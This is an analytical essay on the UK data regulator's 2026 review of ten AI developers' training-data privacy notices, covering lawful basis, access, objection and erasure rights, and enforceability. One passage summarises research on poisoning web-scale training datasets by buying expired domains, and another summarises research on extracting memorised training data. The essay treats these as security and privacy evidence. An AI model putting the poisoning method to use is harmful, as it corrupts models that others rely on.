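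The Stanford study suggests where such a test might go wrong. King and colleagues had to piece together what happens to a chat from main policies, sub-policies and help pages. If the short top page of a layered notice does not mention training, and the explanation is three links down in a help article, the layers leave readers worse informed.

### The case for saying less

Developers and their advisers have several arguments for limited disclosure, and some are better than others.

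One problem is that longer notices do not inform anybody. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that an American who read the policy of every website they visited would spend around 200 hours a year doing so. AI makes notices harder to write. Cripps told the ICO that organisations would struggle to explain concisely and clearly how generative models work.

The mathematics of training is hard to explain to a stranger, but people mostly don't need to know how the models work. A developer can simply say, "We copied public posts from these sites, we use them to train our models, and you can object here." The ICO's answer to the problem of length is layering, which allows a developer to put that sentence at the top and the full list of sites behind a link. Few people would open the list, but journalists, researchers and forum moderators might, and they could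 tell others what it contains.

Developers also cite the number of people involved as a justification, but that only excuses them from writing to each person. Publishing a description of the sources takes about the same effort whether it covers a thousand people or a billion.

Trade secrets are a more serious matter. The choice and mixture of training data affects how good a model is, and a rival could learn from a detailed account of it. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld details of its dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Articles 13 and 14 contain no general exception for trade secrets, but they don't seem to require a company to disclose exactly how it selected and mixed its data. The people in the data mainly want to know the sources, while a competitor would most like to know the proportions, the quality filters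 and the order of training.

IBM's score of 95 in the transparency index shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do. According to Wan and colleagues, it was the only company that gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. IBM is an imperfect example because it sells mainly to businesses that want reassurance about where a model came from, and its models do not compete with the most capable ones. Google or OpenAI might lose more by disclosing as much, but a privacy notice would require much less than IBM provides.

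Developers may also be vague about their training data to protect themselves from copyright claims. Authors, publishers and artists have sued many of them, and a list of sources is useful to a claimant. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Data protection law does not recognise avoiding such claims as a reason for being vague, and a company would be unlikely to offer that reason to the ICO.

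Some good evidence supports the security argument. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2023) studied public datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Developers download the content at those addresses themselves. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, which an attacker could buy and fill with new content that later downloaders would train on. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of two large image datasets, and small amounts of planted data can be enough to change how a model behaves.

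A developer could reasonably cite this as a reason not to publish the exact web addresses it crawls before or during a crawl. The argument is much weaker afterwards, because nobody can alter the developer's own copy by buying an old domain. An attacker could still use the list to see which sites the company might visit next time, but could guess most of the large ones anyway, and naming sites reveals less than naming individual pages. Security may therefore justify some delay and some loss of detail, but it would not justify telling people only that their data came from the internet.

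## What each developer changed or promised

Press accounts of the October 2026 report give individual details for only two of the ten developers. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users, and Apple has promised to add information to its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment (LIA). For the other eight, the coverage describes only the kinds of change the group made as a whole. Some of the eight may have tightened their safeguards without changing what they tell people.

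It is also unclear how many of them have finished. Privacy Laws & Business lists the eight among companies that "have made changes", which would leave only Apple with work to do. But the same article opens with the ICO's looser phrase, "made, or committed to make", and Stan applies that phrase to all ten. According to DIGIT, the ICO is monitoring "developers' progress against their commitments", which suggests that Apple is not the only one with commitments left to meet. Probably some of the eight have acted and others have only agreed to, but it is not possible to tell which.

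Neither Privacy Laws & Business nor Poireault mentions a deadline for any company. The fourth column of the table below is an inference from the changes.

| Developer | Reported change to what it tells people | Made or promised | Shortcoming it would address | Other evidence about its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-user policy now explains distinct purposes across model development | Made | Vague purposes; poor information for non-users | Stanford study; transparency index; its own user notices |
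| Apple | Privacy documentation and LIA to cover purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters | Promised | Vague purposes; little public detail on filters | Its general policy; a 2024 research article |
| Amazon | No individual detail | Unclear | Unknown | Stanford study; transparency index |
| Cohere | No individual detail | Unclear | Unknown | Neither study covers it |
| DeepSeek | No individual detail | Unclear | Unknown | Transparency index; an Italian order of 2025 |
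| Google | No individual detail | Unclear | Unknown | Stanford study; transparency index; its 2023 policy change |
| Meta | No individual detail | Unclear | Unknown | Both studies; its page on generative AI; earlier changes the ICO reported |
| Microsoft | No individual detail | Unclear | Unknown | Stanford study; earlier changes the ICO reported |
| OpenAI | No individual detail | Unclear | Unknown | Both studies; its help page on training |
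| Stability AI | No individual detail | Unclear | Unknown | The public dataset behind its early models |

### Anthropic's policy for non-users

Anthropic's change is the most useful to examine because the company has already made it and it concerns non-users, who are the hardest people to inform. Privacy Laws & Business doesn't quote the policy's old or new wording, but some of Anthropic's other documents give an idea of what non-users could learn before the change.

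In its 2024 privacy policy, Anthropic named three sources of training data: publicly available information on the internet, datasets obtained through commercial agreements, and data from its users and paid workers. It gave more detail in May 2025 in the system card for its Claude 4 models, a technical document published alongside them. Anthropic wrote that its crawler followed website owners' instructions for crawlers and did not enter pages that require a password or login. It also mentioned cleaning the data by removing duplicates and classifying material.

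A persistent reader could therefore already find out, in general terms, where the data came from and which pages the crawler avoided. Neither document gave a separate purpose for using personal data at each stage of development. Someone without an account could have learned that Anthropic used web pages to train models, but not much about what the company was trying to achieve with them at each stage.

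The update seems consistent with the ICO's position since 2024. *The Law and AI*, a summary of the consultation's outcome by the law firm Edwin Coe, describes the regulator as wanting purposes to be explicit and specific. A policy that describes a model's development stage by stage is a natural way to meet that demand.

The new explanation could make it easier for the man with the old post on the debt-advice forum to object to one use of the post without objecting to another.

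He still can't learn from a list of purposes whether Anthropic has his post. He would need the names of the websites, or some way to search them, and the reported change concerns neither. If Anthropic does have the post, he also can't tell which models it trained on the post, or whether one of its filters removed his name first. Many people would presumably want to know whether a company has their data before they think about what it is for.

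| Question the man might ask | Does a clearer statement of purposes help? |
|---|---|
| Does Anthropic use data about people without accounts? | Yes, although it already had a policy for them |
| What does it use such data for at each stage? | Yes, if the stages mean something to a lay reader |
| Did it copy this particular forum? | No |
| Did a filter remove his name or the whole post? | No |
| Which models did it train on the post? | No |

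How much the update helps also depends on its wording. Engineers treat "pre-training", "post-training" and "evaluation" as distinct purposes, but a reader who has never trained a model will think they mean the same thing. A good test is whether a reader could say how two of the purposes would affect him differently. For example, Anthropic could explain in two sentences, without jargon, that a model learns general patterns from an enormous number of pages in pre-training, while the smaller set of examples used in post-training has much more influence on how the finished assistant answers.

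Anthropic gave its own users a more practical explanation. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that people on the Free, Pro and Max plans could choose whether to let the company use their data to improve its models. Its reasons included detecting harmful content more accurately and improving the models' coding, analysis and reasoning. Anthropic would keep the data of people who agreed for five years, and users could change their preference at any time. The preset switch on the consent screen was a weakness, but users could still learn the purpose, the retention period and how to refuse from one short announcement.

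Anthropic would find it harder to write a comparable announcement for non-users, since it has no settings page to offer them. Without knowing who the reader is, it could still state how long it keeps scraped pages and whether an objection affects existing models or only future ones.

When someone enters another person's data into Claude, whether Anthropic may train on it depends partly on the type of account. The new terms announced in 2025 did not apply to Anthropic's commercial services, such as Claude for Work and Claude for Education, or to businesses that reach its models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic has said that it does not train on commercial customers' content by default. For example, if a manager pastes an employee's email about her sick leave into Claude through his employer's account, Anthropic will normally not train on it, but it may if he uses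 his own Pro account and has left the training setting on.

The employee can find out which it was only by asking him. No policy could answer the question for her individually, but one for non-users could explain that the answer depends on the other person's account and settings. She would then know whom to ask, and a few managers might be more careful.

### Apple's promise

Apple has promised to update its "privacy documentation". It has many privacy notices, so the phrase could refer to several documents, and who is likely to read the new information will depend on which one Apple chooses.

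Apple (2025) explains how its notices fit together in its general privacy policy, which it updated on 30 July 2025, more than a year before the ICO reported the promise. The company also provides information about individual products and features, marked with a special icon, which people can review before they use a feature, or later in their settings or online. This is sensible for iPhone users because the explanation appears roughly when it matters.

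It does very little for people whose web pages Apple's crawler has copied. They may never have owned an Apple device, and they will never see the icon of a feature they do not use. If Apple adds the new details only to the product information for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, it will mainly inform its customers. The general policy would be a better place, and a page for non-users would be better still.

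In its general policy, Apple commits to treating any data relating to an identified or identifiable individual as personal data, "no matter where the individual lives". Under this definition, a named person's blog post is still personal data after Apple copies it, so Apple would struggle to argue that its privacy documentation need not cover scraped pages.

Apple has already published some of what it has promised to explain, but in a June 2024 article by its machine learning researchers, where few people would look for it. Introducing the company's new foundation models, the researchers wrote that Apple trained the models on licensed data and on public web data collected by its crawler, and that it did not use its customers' private personal data or their interactions with its products. They also mentioned filters that removed identifying details such as social security and credit card numbers.

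Apple could meet part of its promise by moving a few sentences from a research article to a privacy page, where people with privacy questions will look. But British readers would need more than the 2024 text, which mentions American social security numbers. They would want to know whether the filters also catch National Insurance numbers, home addresses and NHS numbers.

The phrase "safety measures" is ambiguous too. In a privacy document, it could mean protections for personal data, such as limits on who can see the training set. AI developers also use "safety" to mean stopping a model from giving dangerous or offensive answers. Apple could meet the wording of its promise by describing only how it prevents harmful outputs, without explaining how it protects people's data.

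UK law does not require companies to publish a legitimate interests assessment (LIA), and most keep theirs internal. A fuller LIA would help the ICO check Apple's reasoning, but the public would learn nothing from it unless Apple released it or a summary.

Outsiders would want to read parts of Apple's assessment. The law firm Cooley advises developers that rely on legitimate interests for web scraping to assess and document whether they need to scrape or could realistically license the data instead, and to document how they intend to meet their transparency obligations. Apple uses both licensed and scraped data, so its assessment should explain why the licensed data is not enough.

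Cooley questions the ICO's basis for concluding that a young licensing market would provide enough personal data to train the latest models. If Apple has evidence that it would not, publishing that evidence would help other developers and the public. People whose pages Apple scraped have an even stronger interest in seeing its case if that case is weak.

Publishing these assessments could make them less candid. A lawyer who expects journalists to read an LIA will be less willing to write that a filter misses many names or that a cheaper alternative was available. Publishing a summary and giving the regulator a fuller version would avoid most of this problem. Apple's promise, as Privacy Laws & Business reports it, would allow this but doesn't require it. It would equally allow a detailed LIA or a single new sentence in the privacy policy.

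### Google, Meta and OpenAI

The coverage doesn't list individual changes by Google, Meta or OpenAI. All three have publicly explained their training before, so readers can compare any new wording with those earlier explanations.

In July 2023 Google changed a sentence in its privacy policy about its use of publicly available online information. Google had previously said it used this information to help train its "language models" and build features like Google Translate. It changed "language models" to "AI models" and added its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, and its cloud AI services. The new sentence was open about training on public web data, but it covered nearly everything Google might do with the web, and readers could not tell from it which sites the company used or at what stage.

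Google gave chatbot users more exact information. It told them that human reviewers read some conversations and that it could keep the reviewed ones for up to three years. The 2023 sentence included no comparable figure for people whose blogs Google had copied. The UK GDPR requires a notice to cover retention, so the retention period is a useful detail to look for in any later version.

Google also keeps earlier versions of its privacy policy online and marks what changed between them, so anyone can check whether it has altered its general policy since the ICO began supervising it in 2025. However, Google explains some of its handling of Gemini data on separate pages, and an improvement there would not necessarily appear in the policy's archive.

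Meta has been more specific about non-users. It has explained on its page about privacy and generative AI that public or licensed training data may include personal information, such as the name and contact details of a blog post's author. It also said that it may process information about people without accounts, such as someone in a photograph that a user shares.

Those examples are better than most of what lawyers write on the subject. A woman who has never joined Facebook can understand from them how a picture of her at a friend's wedding might reach Meta's training data. She can't find out whether it did, and this may be unavoidable, since Meta would have to do something much more intrusive to match her face to old photographs. Meta has less of an excuse with blogs, because it could list the sites it copied without identifying anybody.

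OpenAI has listed three sources of data on its help page about how it develops its models: information publicly available on the internet, information from partnerships with third parties, and information that its users, trainers and researchers provide. The list is easy to follow, and a reader would struggle to tell it apart from Anthropic's 2024 list. The categories are accurate but not very informative, because they cover almost any source of data a developer could have.

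Readers could sometimes learn more from business news than from privacy notices. In 2024 Reddit, the discussion site, announced agreements that gave Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts. OpenAI also announced deals with the *Financial Times* and other publishers. A Reddit user who saw the announcements would at least know which companies to ask about their posts, which they could not have learned from the phrase "partnerships with third parties". A company that has named a partner in a press release would find it difficult to argue that the name is too sensitive for a privacy notice.

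King and colleagues' study of six companies included all three. It appeared in September 2025, so it gives a fairly good picture of what they told users early in the ICO's programme. Another team could apply the same coding scheme to the current policies and count the omissions that remain, at least for chats. That count would be more informative than the number of companies that agreed to make a change, because one company might fix five omissions and another only one.

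### Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Stability AI

The ICO had already reported changes at Microsoft and Meta in January 2026, and the coverage doesn't show whether the October report counts those again or refers to new ones. The January changes also covered Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn, but the October list gives only the parent company's name. LinkedIn trains on its own members' data, so a change to its notice might do nothing for somebody who uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

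Amazon develops its own models and also sells access to other companies' models, including Anthropic's, through Bedrock. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* says responsibility is hard to allocate partly because companies develop, use and distribute generative AI in different ways. A customer using a shop's chatbot that runs on Bedrock might be talking to an Amazon model or an Anthropic one. A clearer notice from Amazon about its own models would help only if the shop told the customer that its chatbot used one of them.

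Cohere is in a similar position. It sells mainly to businesses, so few members of the public are likely to visit its website, however good its privacy notice is. The information it gives its customers may matter more, since they can include it in notices to their own users. People whose scraped data Cohere uses would still depend on its public notice. It is unclear from the reported changes whether Cohere improved its public notice or the information it gives customers.

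DeepSeek's presence on the list is more surprising. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered the Chinese company to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. If it has since agreed to change its practices at the British regulator's request, its attitude to regulators has changed considerably, even if the change to its practices is small. It would help to know whether DeepSeek has changed a notice or only promised to, because a company that recently disputed a regulator's authority has given people less reason to trust its promises.

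Stability AI, which develops image models, offers the best example of how people can use a specific list of sources. It trained its early Stable Diffusion models on parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion image links and captions. Because the dataset was public, another company could build a website for searching it. In 2022 an American artist searched the site for pictures of herself and found photographs her doctor had taken for her medical records.

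She learned this within minutes by searching the dataset, without any help from a privacy notice. A statement that Stability AI trained on publicly available images would have given her no reason to suspect that medical photographs were among them, and neither would a careful account of the company's purposes. The search was possible because a non-profit group had published the whole dataset, which also exposed the addresses of sensitive images to everyone else. A developer could avoid some of that risk by letting people search for a website's name or upload their own picture, without publishing the full list.

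This suggests that a developer with a searchable record of its sources could offer people much more than Anthropic and Apple reportedly added. It doesn't show what Stability AI changed for the ICO, or whether the company used the same dataset for its later models.

### The companies' responses

Neither Poireault nor Privacy Laws & Business quotes a response from any of the ten developers. DIGIT quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying the regulator had "secured real commitments" that would help people understand and control the use of their data. He was describing his own organisation's achievement, so his statement is weak evidence of what the companies think they agreed to.

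Developers have some reason not to publicize changes they make at a regulator's request. Announcing an improved explanation invites questions about what was wrong with the old one, and people suing the company might quote the answer. But cooperation can also be good publicity. When Meta announced in September 2024 that it would begin training on UK users' public posts, after pausing its plans to address the ICO's concerns, it welcomed the regulator's constructive approach.

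A statement from each company would also help to establish why it changed its notice. Developers had several reasons to revise their notices in 2026, including the new UK duty to tell people they can complain to the organisation itself and the EU's draft guidelines on scraping. A new paragraph on training in Google's policy, for example, would not show that the ICO had asked for it. The published descriptions for Anthropic and Apple are specific enough to match against the text of their notices. Even a clear improvement by one of the other eight would be difficult to credit to the programme unless the company or the ICO confirmed the connection.

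## How transparency affects the lawful basis and people's rights

A poor privacy notice weakens a developer's claim that it was allowed to use personal data for training. UK law requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data, and for scraped pages the only realistic basis depends partly on whether people know about the use and can object to it. If that basis fails, the training was unlawful, and rewriting the notice afterwards can't give people back the chance to object before the training happened.

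In its 2024 consultation response, the ICO ruled out five of the six lawful bases that the UK GDPR then offered, leaving only legitimate interests. A commercial developer has no contract with the people whose pages it copies, no legal obligation to copy them and no official task to perform, and it isn't copying them to protect anyone's life. Consent doesn't work because the developer has no direct relationship with these people, and they could not easily withdraw consent if removing their data meant retraining the model. Parliament has since added a seventh basis for a short list of purposes, such as detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, but training AI models is not on the list.

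A developer relying on legitimate interests does not need people to agree in advance, but they have a right to object. If it cannot remove someone's data from a model, it will struggle to honour an objection, just as it would struggle to honour a withdrawal of consent.

Many developers told the ICO that they never intended to process personal data and did so only incidentally. The ICO replied that the law applies whether or not the processing is intentional.

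### The legitimate interests test

Article 6(1)(f) of the UK GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data when necessary for its own or someone else's legitimate interests, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned override them. The ICO treats this as three tests, all of which a developer must pass: it must have a legitimate interest (purpose), it must need the data to pursue that interest (necessity), and the effect on people must not outweigh the interest (balancing).

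On the purpose test, several respondents to the consultation argued that all generative AI is innovative and that innovation benefits society. The ICO wants developers to give evidence of the likely benefits instead of assuming them. A developer may rely on a generic or even trivial interest, but it will then find it harder to pass the balancing test or override someone's objection.

The notice has to state the same purposes as the assessment, in words that help people understand why the company is using their data. If a developer's notice says only "to improve our services", either its assessment is equally vague or it told the regulator more than it told the public. Vague purposes also undermine the next step, because nobody can judge whether scraped data is necessary for an undefined aim.

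The ICO changed its position on necessity during 2024. It first thought that most generative AI training probably needed data on the scale that scraping provides. Technology companies agreed, adding that large and varied datasets help to avoid bias. The creative industries replied that developers could license data from publishers, and by December the ICO no longer considered the question settled. It now expects developers to explain why they can't use another source.

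Both sides could be partly right, because a developer may need text on the scale of the web without needing the names in it. A model could presumably learn how people write about money troubles from the 2009 debt-advice post without learning who was three months behind with his mortgage. The ICO asks developers to justify each type of data they collect, so under its approach a developer that scrapes the forum would have to justify keeping the man's name as well as copying the page.

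The notice matters most in the balancing test, which considers what people would reasonably expect. A recital to the UK GDPR refers to their expectations "at the time and in the context of the collection" of the data. The ICO wrote that a practice does not become expected by being common, particularly when a company trains a model on data that someone provided years earlier for a different purpose. A developer could argue that the relevant time is when its crawler copied the page, when chatbots were already widely known, but the ICO looks further back. A notice published in 2026 can do very little to change what someone expected when they provided their data in 2009.

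Transparency can help people object to the use of their data. The ICO classes web scraping for AI training as high-risk and invisible processing, and it concluded that developers are "likely to struggle to pass the balancing test" where poor transparency contributes to people being unable to exercise their rights. This does not mean that a bad notice always defeats the lawful basis. The ICO also wrote that it knew of many organisations that were not meeting their basic duties under Article 14 when they scraped data for generative AI.

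A good notice alone is not enough to pass the test, because the developer must also weigh other effects, including financial ones. The ICO gives the example of a fashion model who loses work because somebody has used AI to create a digital version of her. The developer must also meet an extra legal condition for any special category data, even data it collected by accident.

The developer can count safeguards in its favour in the balancing test, but in 2024 the ICO had not received enough verifiable evidence to judge whether the technical safeguards worked. It also found that many organisations built their compliance around "personally identifiable information", which is narrower than personal data in UK law. A developer that does this may delete only the man's name and email address, but somebody who knew him could still recognise him from the name of the firm, the month he lost his job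 and the size of his arrears.

Press accounts of the October 2026 report describe no change to the three-part test, but they suggest that the ICO has started to examine how particular companies apply it. Apple has promised to describe its purposes and filters in both its assessment and its privacy documentation, which fits the view that the two should match. The demand that developers show their safeguards materially reduce risk responds to the evidence that was missing in 2024. Privacy Laws & Business reports no conclusion on whether any of the ten companies passes the test.

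### Asking for a copy

An AI registry, which one civil society organisation proposed to the ICO, could save the man on the debt-advice forum from reading every developer's notice in turn. Suppose he has found the right notice without one and learned that the company trains its models on public forums. He now wants to know whether the company has his post.

Article 15 gives him the right to ask the developer whether it holds his data. The developer must normally reply within a month, free of charge. If it holds his data, it must give him a copy, along with its purposes for using the data, the recipients, the retention period and any available information about the source. The 2025 Act limits this to what the developer can find through a reasonable and proportionate search.

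A chatbot could draft his requests to all ten developers in a few minutes. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), published on 11 November, notes that people increasingly use AI to help make such requests, and explains how organisations can handle them under the existing rules. He needs each notice to give an address for requests from people without accounts and to list the details that would help the company find his post, such as the web address of the page, his username and the approximate date.

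People often can't exercise their rights over training data because developers do not organise it by person. Under Article 11 of the UK GDPR, an organisation need not keep or obtain extra information merely to identify people, and it may refuse a request if it can demonstrate that it can't identify the person making it. The law firm Cripps told the ICO in 2024 that the existing mechanisms for erasure, correction and objection were not fit for purpose because people's data was difficult to identify in large datasets. It thought developers had not designed their systems with these rights in mind.

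Technology trade bodies went further, arguing that data in a model is not personal data if the developer cannot identify whom it relates to. That rule would favour developers that never tried to identify anyone. The ICO answered that developers must justify their use of Article 11 case by case, tell the person that they can't identify him or her, and offer easy ways to supply more information.

There is also good evidence that developers can search very large text collections. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes a model's answer and, within seconds, finds matching passages in the trillions of words and word fragments used to train the model. The institute had to index the whole collection beforehand, and a company with several datasets would have to pay for similar indexing. But the man can supply an exact sentence or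 web address to search for, so a developer that says it cannot search its training data is limited more by what it has chosen to build than by the technology.

Matching the post to the right person is harder. If he gives only his name, the search may return posts by a dozen people with the same name, and the developer could send him a stranger's medical history. He might have to show that he still controls the forum account, and after 17 years he may not be able to. A notice can prevent some of these failures by explaining what proof the company will accept, but it can't restore his access to the account.

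The developer may also have deleted the scraped pages after training. This protects people in one way, because nobody can steal a deleted dataset. But the company can then truthfully tell a person that it has no copy of a page containing their data, while still offering a chatbot trained on that page.

### Objecting to the training

A person can object under Article 21 when an organisation relies on legitimate interests, so the man needs to know that this is the developer's lawful basis. He has to give grounds relating to his own situation, such as that he is applying for jobs in finance and does not want a chatbot to connect his name with old debts. The developer must then stop using his data unless it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds that override his interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

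In principle, this puts him in a strong position, because the developer has to justify continuing to use his data. It would struggle to argue that one forum post among billions of pages is vital to the model. Its better argument is that removing the post from a finished model would cost far too much, but that argument rests on the developer's engineering rather than the value of his data.

A developer can make that argument only after training. Before then, it can honour an objection with very little effort by deleting a page or adding a web address to a list of exclusions. The date of the notice therefore matters as much as its wording. If a developer announces in June that it will start training in September and provides an objection form, people have a real choice, whereas a form published with the finished model can affect only the next model.

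Article 21 also requires the organisation to tell people explicitly about their right to object, clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them. This safeguard does little for non-users, who would need it most, if the developer never writes to them. The sensible substitute is to put the right to object near the top of the public notice, with a form that doesn't require an account.

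### Asking for erasure

If the man's objection succeeds, he can usually have the data erased under Article 17. He can also demand erasure if the developer used the data unlawfully. A developer that failed the balancing test, partly because of a poor notice, would therefore have no right to keep his post, whatever his reasons for objecting. The ICO accepts that erasure does not apply where the developer still has an overriding legitimate interest in continuing to use the data, but it expects the developer to make a decision on each request.

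Once somebody has found the post in a stored dataset, deleting it is straightforward, but removing its influence from a trained model is difficult. The developer could retrain the model without the post, which the ICO described in 2024 as extremely expensive and slow. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on particular data, but the responses the ICO received mainly discussed the theory rather than practical use.

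Developers prefer output filters, which block certain answers without changing the model. The ICO considers that filters may not be enough because they do not remove the data. Civil society groups added that users can often get round them by rewording their questions. Filters can also affect the wrong people. Jon Baines, who writes the blog *Information Rights and Wrongs*, points out that if a chatbot suppressed the words "Jon Baines" at his request, it might also stop answering questions about a namesake who runs a travel company. He argues that a name on its own is not his personal data. In the forum case, the chatbot could still repeat the rest of the man's story even if a filter blocked his name.

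Some developers compared themselves to search engines, which the courts have allowed to keep crawling the web. The ICO was not persuaded, partly because people can have a search result delisted, while developers' current practices make it difficult to do anything similar.

A notice that lists "the right to erasure" satisfies the wording of Article 14, but it would mislead the man if the company can delete only its stored copy. An honest notice might say, "We can delete your page from our stored data and leave it out of future models. We can't remove it from models we have already trained, but we can try to stop them from repeating it."

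### Whether a model contains personal data

The difficulty with erasure would matter less if trained models held no personal data, and some developers argue that their models do not "store" any. Hamburg's data protection authority made a similar argument about language models in a 2024 discussion paper, reasoning that they hold fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, not records about people.

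The ICO says that models can contain personal data. It said this about AI in general in 2020, and added in 2024 that generative models may embed training data in a form that someone can retrieve. It did not say that every model does, and it called for more research into when the risk arises. If a model does contain personal data, the ICO expects the organisation responsible to have a way to handle people's requests about both the model and the training data.

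Later research supports the cautious "can". In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues gave models the beginnings of passages from published books and calculated how likely the models were to continue them word for word. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including a Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

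Unlike forum posts, famous books are copied and quoted all over the web, and models memorise repeated text much more readily than text they have seen once. The man's post is therefore probably not recoverable word for word, but the evidence does not rule it out. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered a person's contact details from an earlier model, GPT-2, even though they appeared in only one document in the training data. The book study does settle the narrower point that a file of numbers can hold long stretches of its training text.

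This affects several ordinary parts of a privacy notice. If a developer deletes its scraped pages after a year but keeps the model for five, "we keep the data for one year" may be wrong. The recipients of the data may include every company that receives a copy of the model. The ICO is particularly concerned about open-access models, which anyone can download. Meta, DeepSeek and Stability AI have all released such models and cannot recall the copies. A developer that is unsure whether its model contains personal data could say so and describe how it tested for memorised text. That would be more useful than a flat statement that models do not store information.

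### The ICO's admission and the Government

The ICO does not claim that the ten companies' changes solve these problems, and Privacy Laws & Business quotes its admission that there are technical challenges. The regulator accepts, for example, that how to remove a person's details from a trained model is unresolved, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), which draws on a report in *The Register*.

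The ICO's tone has softened since 2024, when it wrote that, without effective tools to comply with people's requests, and depending on the lawful basis, an organisation's processing "may be unlawful". Two years later it describes the same kind of difficulty as one of the "boundaries of the law", which it is raising with the Government, and it expects privacy technology to keep maturing. The statements are compatible, but the ICO now accepts that the law might have to change, rather than leaving developers to solve the problem or face the consequences.

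The UK Government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* (2026) is a call for evidence that ran from 15 July to 9 September, closing a month before the October report. It mentions difficulties with the lawful basis for using personal data on a large scale and with people's rights. It asks whether the rules on transparency and rights will "remain fit for purpose", and invites worked examples of how organisations handle requests at different stages. The answers were to help ministers choose between more guidance, targeted changes and more fundamental reform. Neither Privacy Laws & Business nor Heaton links the ICO's approach to this call for evidence.

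Parliament could change the law to require developers to keep searchable records of their training data, or to excuse them from requests that they find impractical. The UK Government worries that uncertainty about compliance discourages companies from adopting AI, which is more naturally an argument for excusing developers. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, warned in *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* that people's rights erode when organisations can no longer identify what personal data they hold. It also listed proposals to narrow the definition of personal data among the risks. The law may not change soon. Sir Keir Starmer's government launched the call for evidence, and the law firm Osborne Clarke says in its *Regulatory Outlook* bulletin that it is unclear whether the new government under Andy Burnham will take it further.

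### How much a better notice can do

One reading is that better notices are the realistic remedy, because developers can write them now, without waiting for unlearning to work. Retraining a large model after every successful request would make the model almost impossible to offer, and few people would think that a proportionate response to one old forum post. Developers also replace their models often, so if a clear notice leads someone to object and the company leaves their page out of later training, their data should gradually drop out of use as the company retires its older models.

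This is a decent argument, but it depends on the developer deleting the page and not collecting it again from another copy of the forum. It doesn't work for models that people have already downloaded, which may stay in use for many years.

Privacy International concluded in its *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* that the major generative models cannot uphold people's rights under the UK GDPR, and that the law should not permit technology designed this way merely for the sake of innovation. Other civil society respondents told the ICO that developers must retrain non-compliant models on compliant data. If these respondents are right, a better notice would mostly give people a more accurate description of how their data is used, without enabling them to stop it.

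A better notice could even leave people slightly worse off, because transparency counts in the developer's favour in the balancing test. The company strengthens its legal position, while the man on the forum may have no more control than before. But the ICO gives weight to transparency largely because it helps people exercise their rights. A notice that leads to a working objection form should therefore count for much more than one that leads to a refusal under Article 11, however well written.

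The case for better notices therefore looks strong for data that developers have not yet used, but fairly weak for models that already exist. If a developer published a notice before its next training run, with a form for submitting a web address, and promised to exclude that page, the man would get most of what he could reasonably want from future models. This would be little burden on the developer and would require neither machine unlearning nor a change in the law. Privacy International is right that he has little control over existing models, and the ICO has more or less admitted this.

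## How the promises are monitored and could be enforced

The ICO says it is monitoring the ten developers' progress, but it has disclosed very little about how it will check that they keep their promises. Neither Poireault nor the other press accounts describe a schedule of reports from the companies, an outside auditor or a plan to publish results. The ICO may have settled these details privately with each developer, but the public can't hold a company to an unannounced deadline.

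Outsiders can check only some of the promises. Anyone can read Anthropic's policy for non-users now, and Apple's revised privacy documentation once Apple updates it. Outsiders could also test the stronger mechanisms for exercising rights by sending each company a few requests and timing the replies. But only the ICO can tell whether the companies' legitimate interests assessments and tests of safeguards have improved, because these are unpublished.

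A short public list of each promise, its due date and whether the company had met it would solve much of this at almost no cost. The need for candour may justify withholding an assessment, but it is a poor reason to withhold the date by which a company agreed to finish it.

The regulator is also changing while it monitors the promises. *The ICO at a turning point*, by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, reports that John Edwards resigned as Information Commissioner in June 2026 during an independent workplace investigation, and that the chief executive, Paul Arnold, temporarily took over his responsibilities. Ministers then announced seven non-executive members of the new board, and less than a week later the incoming government abolished the department that had appointed them. By 2 November, Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried the headline "New Information Commission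 replaces the ICO". The promises don't lapse because of these changes, but an informal arrangement depends on staff remembering what a company agreed to more than a published order does.

### Whether the promises are legally binding

UK data protection law has no procedure for making a company's promise to the ICO legally binding, and nothing in the coverage suggests that the developers signed anything enforceable. If Apple never updates its documents, the ICO can't fine it for breaking its promise. The regulator would have to show that Apple's existing documents, or its use of the data, break the UK GDPR.

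Enforcement would be fairly easy for the purposes of the processing, which every notice must state. But if Apple quietly dropped the part about exclusion filters, which the law does not require a notice to include, the ICO might be able to do no more than complain.

Competition law, by contrast, lets a regulator accept legally binding commitments. In February 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority accepted such commitments from Google over its plan to remove third-party cookies, which track people between websites, from the Chrome browser. Google had to report every quarter, an independent trustee monitored its compliance, and the authority published regular updates until it released Google from the commitments in October 2025. The ICO advised on the case, so it has seen first-hand how a regulator can publicly supervise a company's promises.

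A company can also make its promise to a court, as X did in Ireland. In August 2024 the Irish data protection regulator went to the High Court over X's use of European users' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to suspend the processing, and the following month it gave the court a permanent undertaking about the posts it had collected that summer. A company that breaks an undertaking to a court risks contempt proceedings, which are much more serious than a regulator's disapproval.

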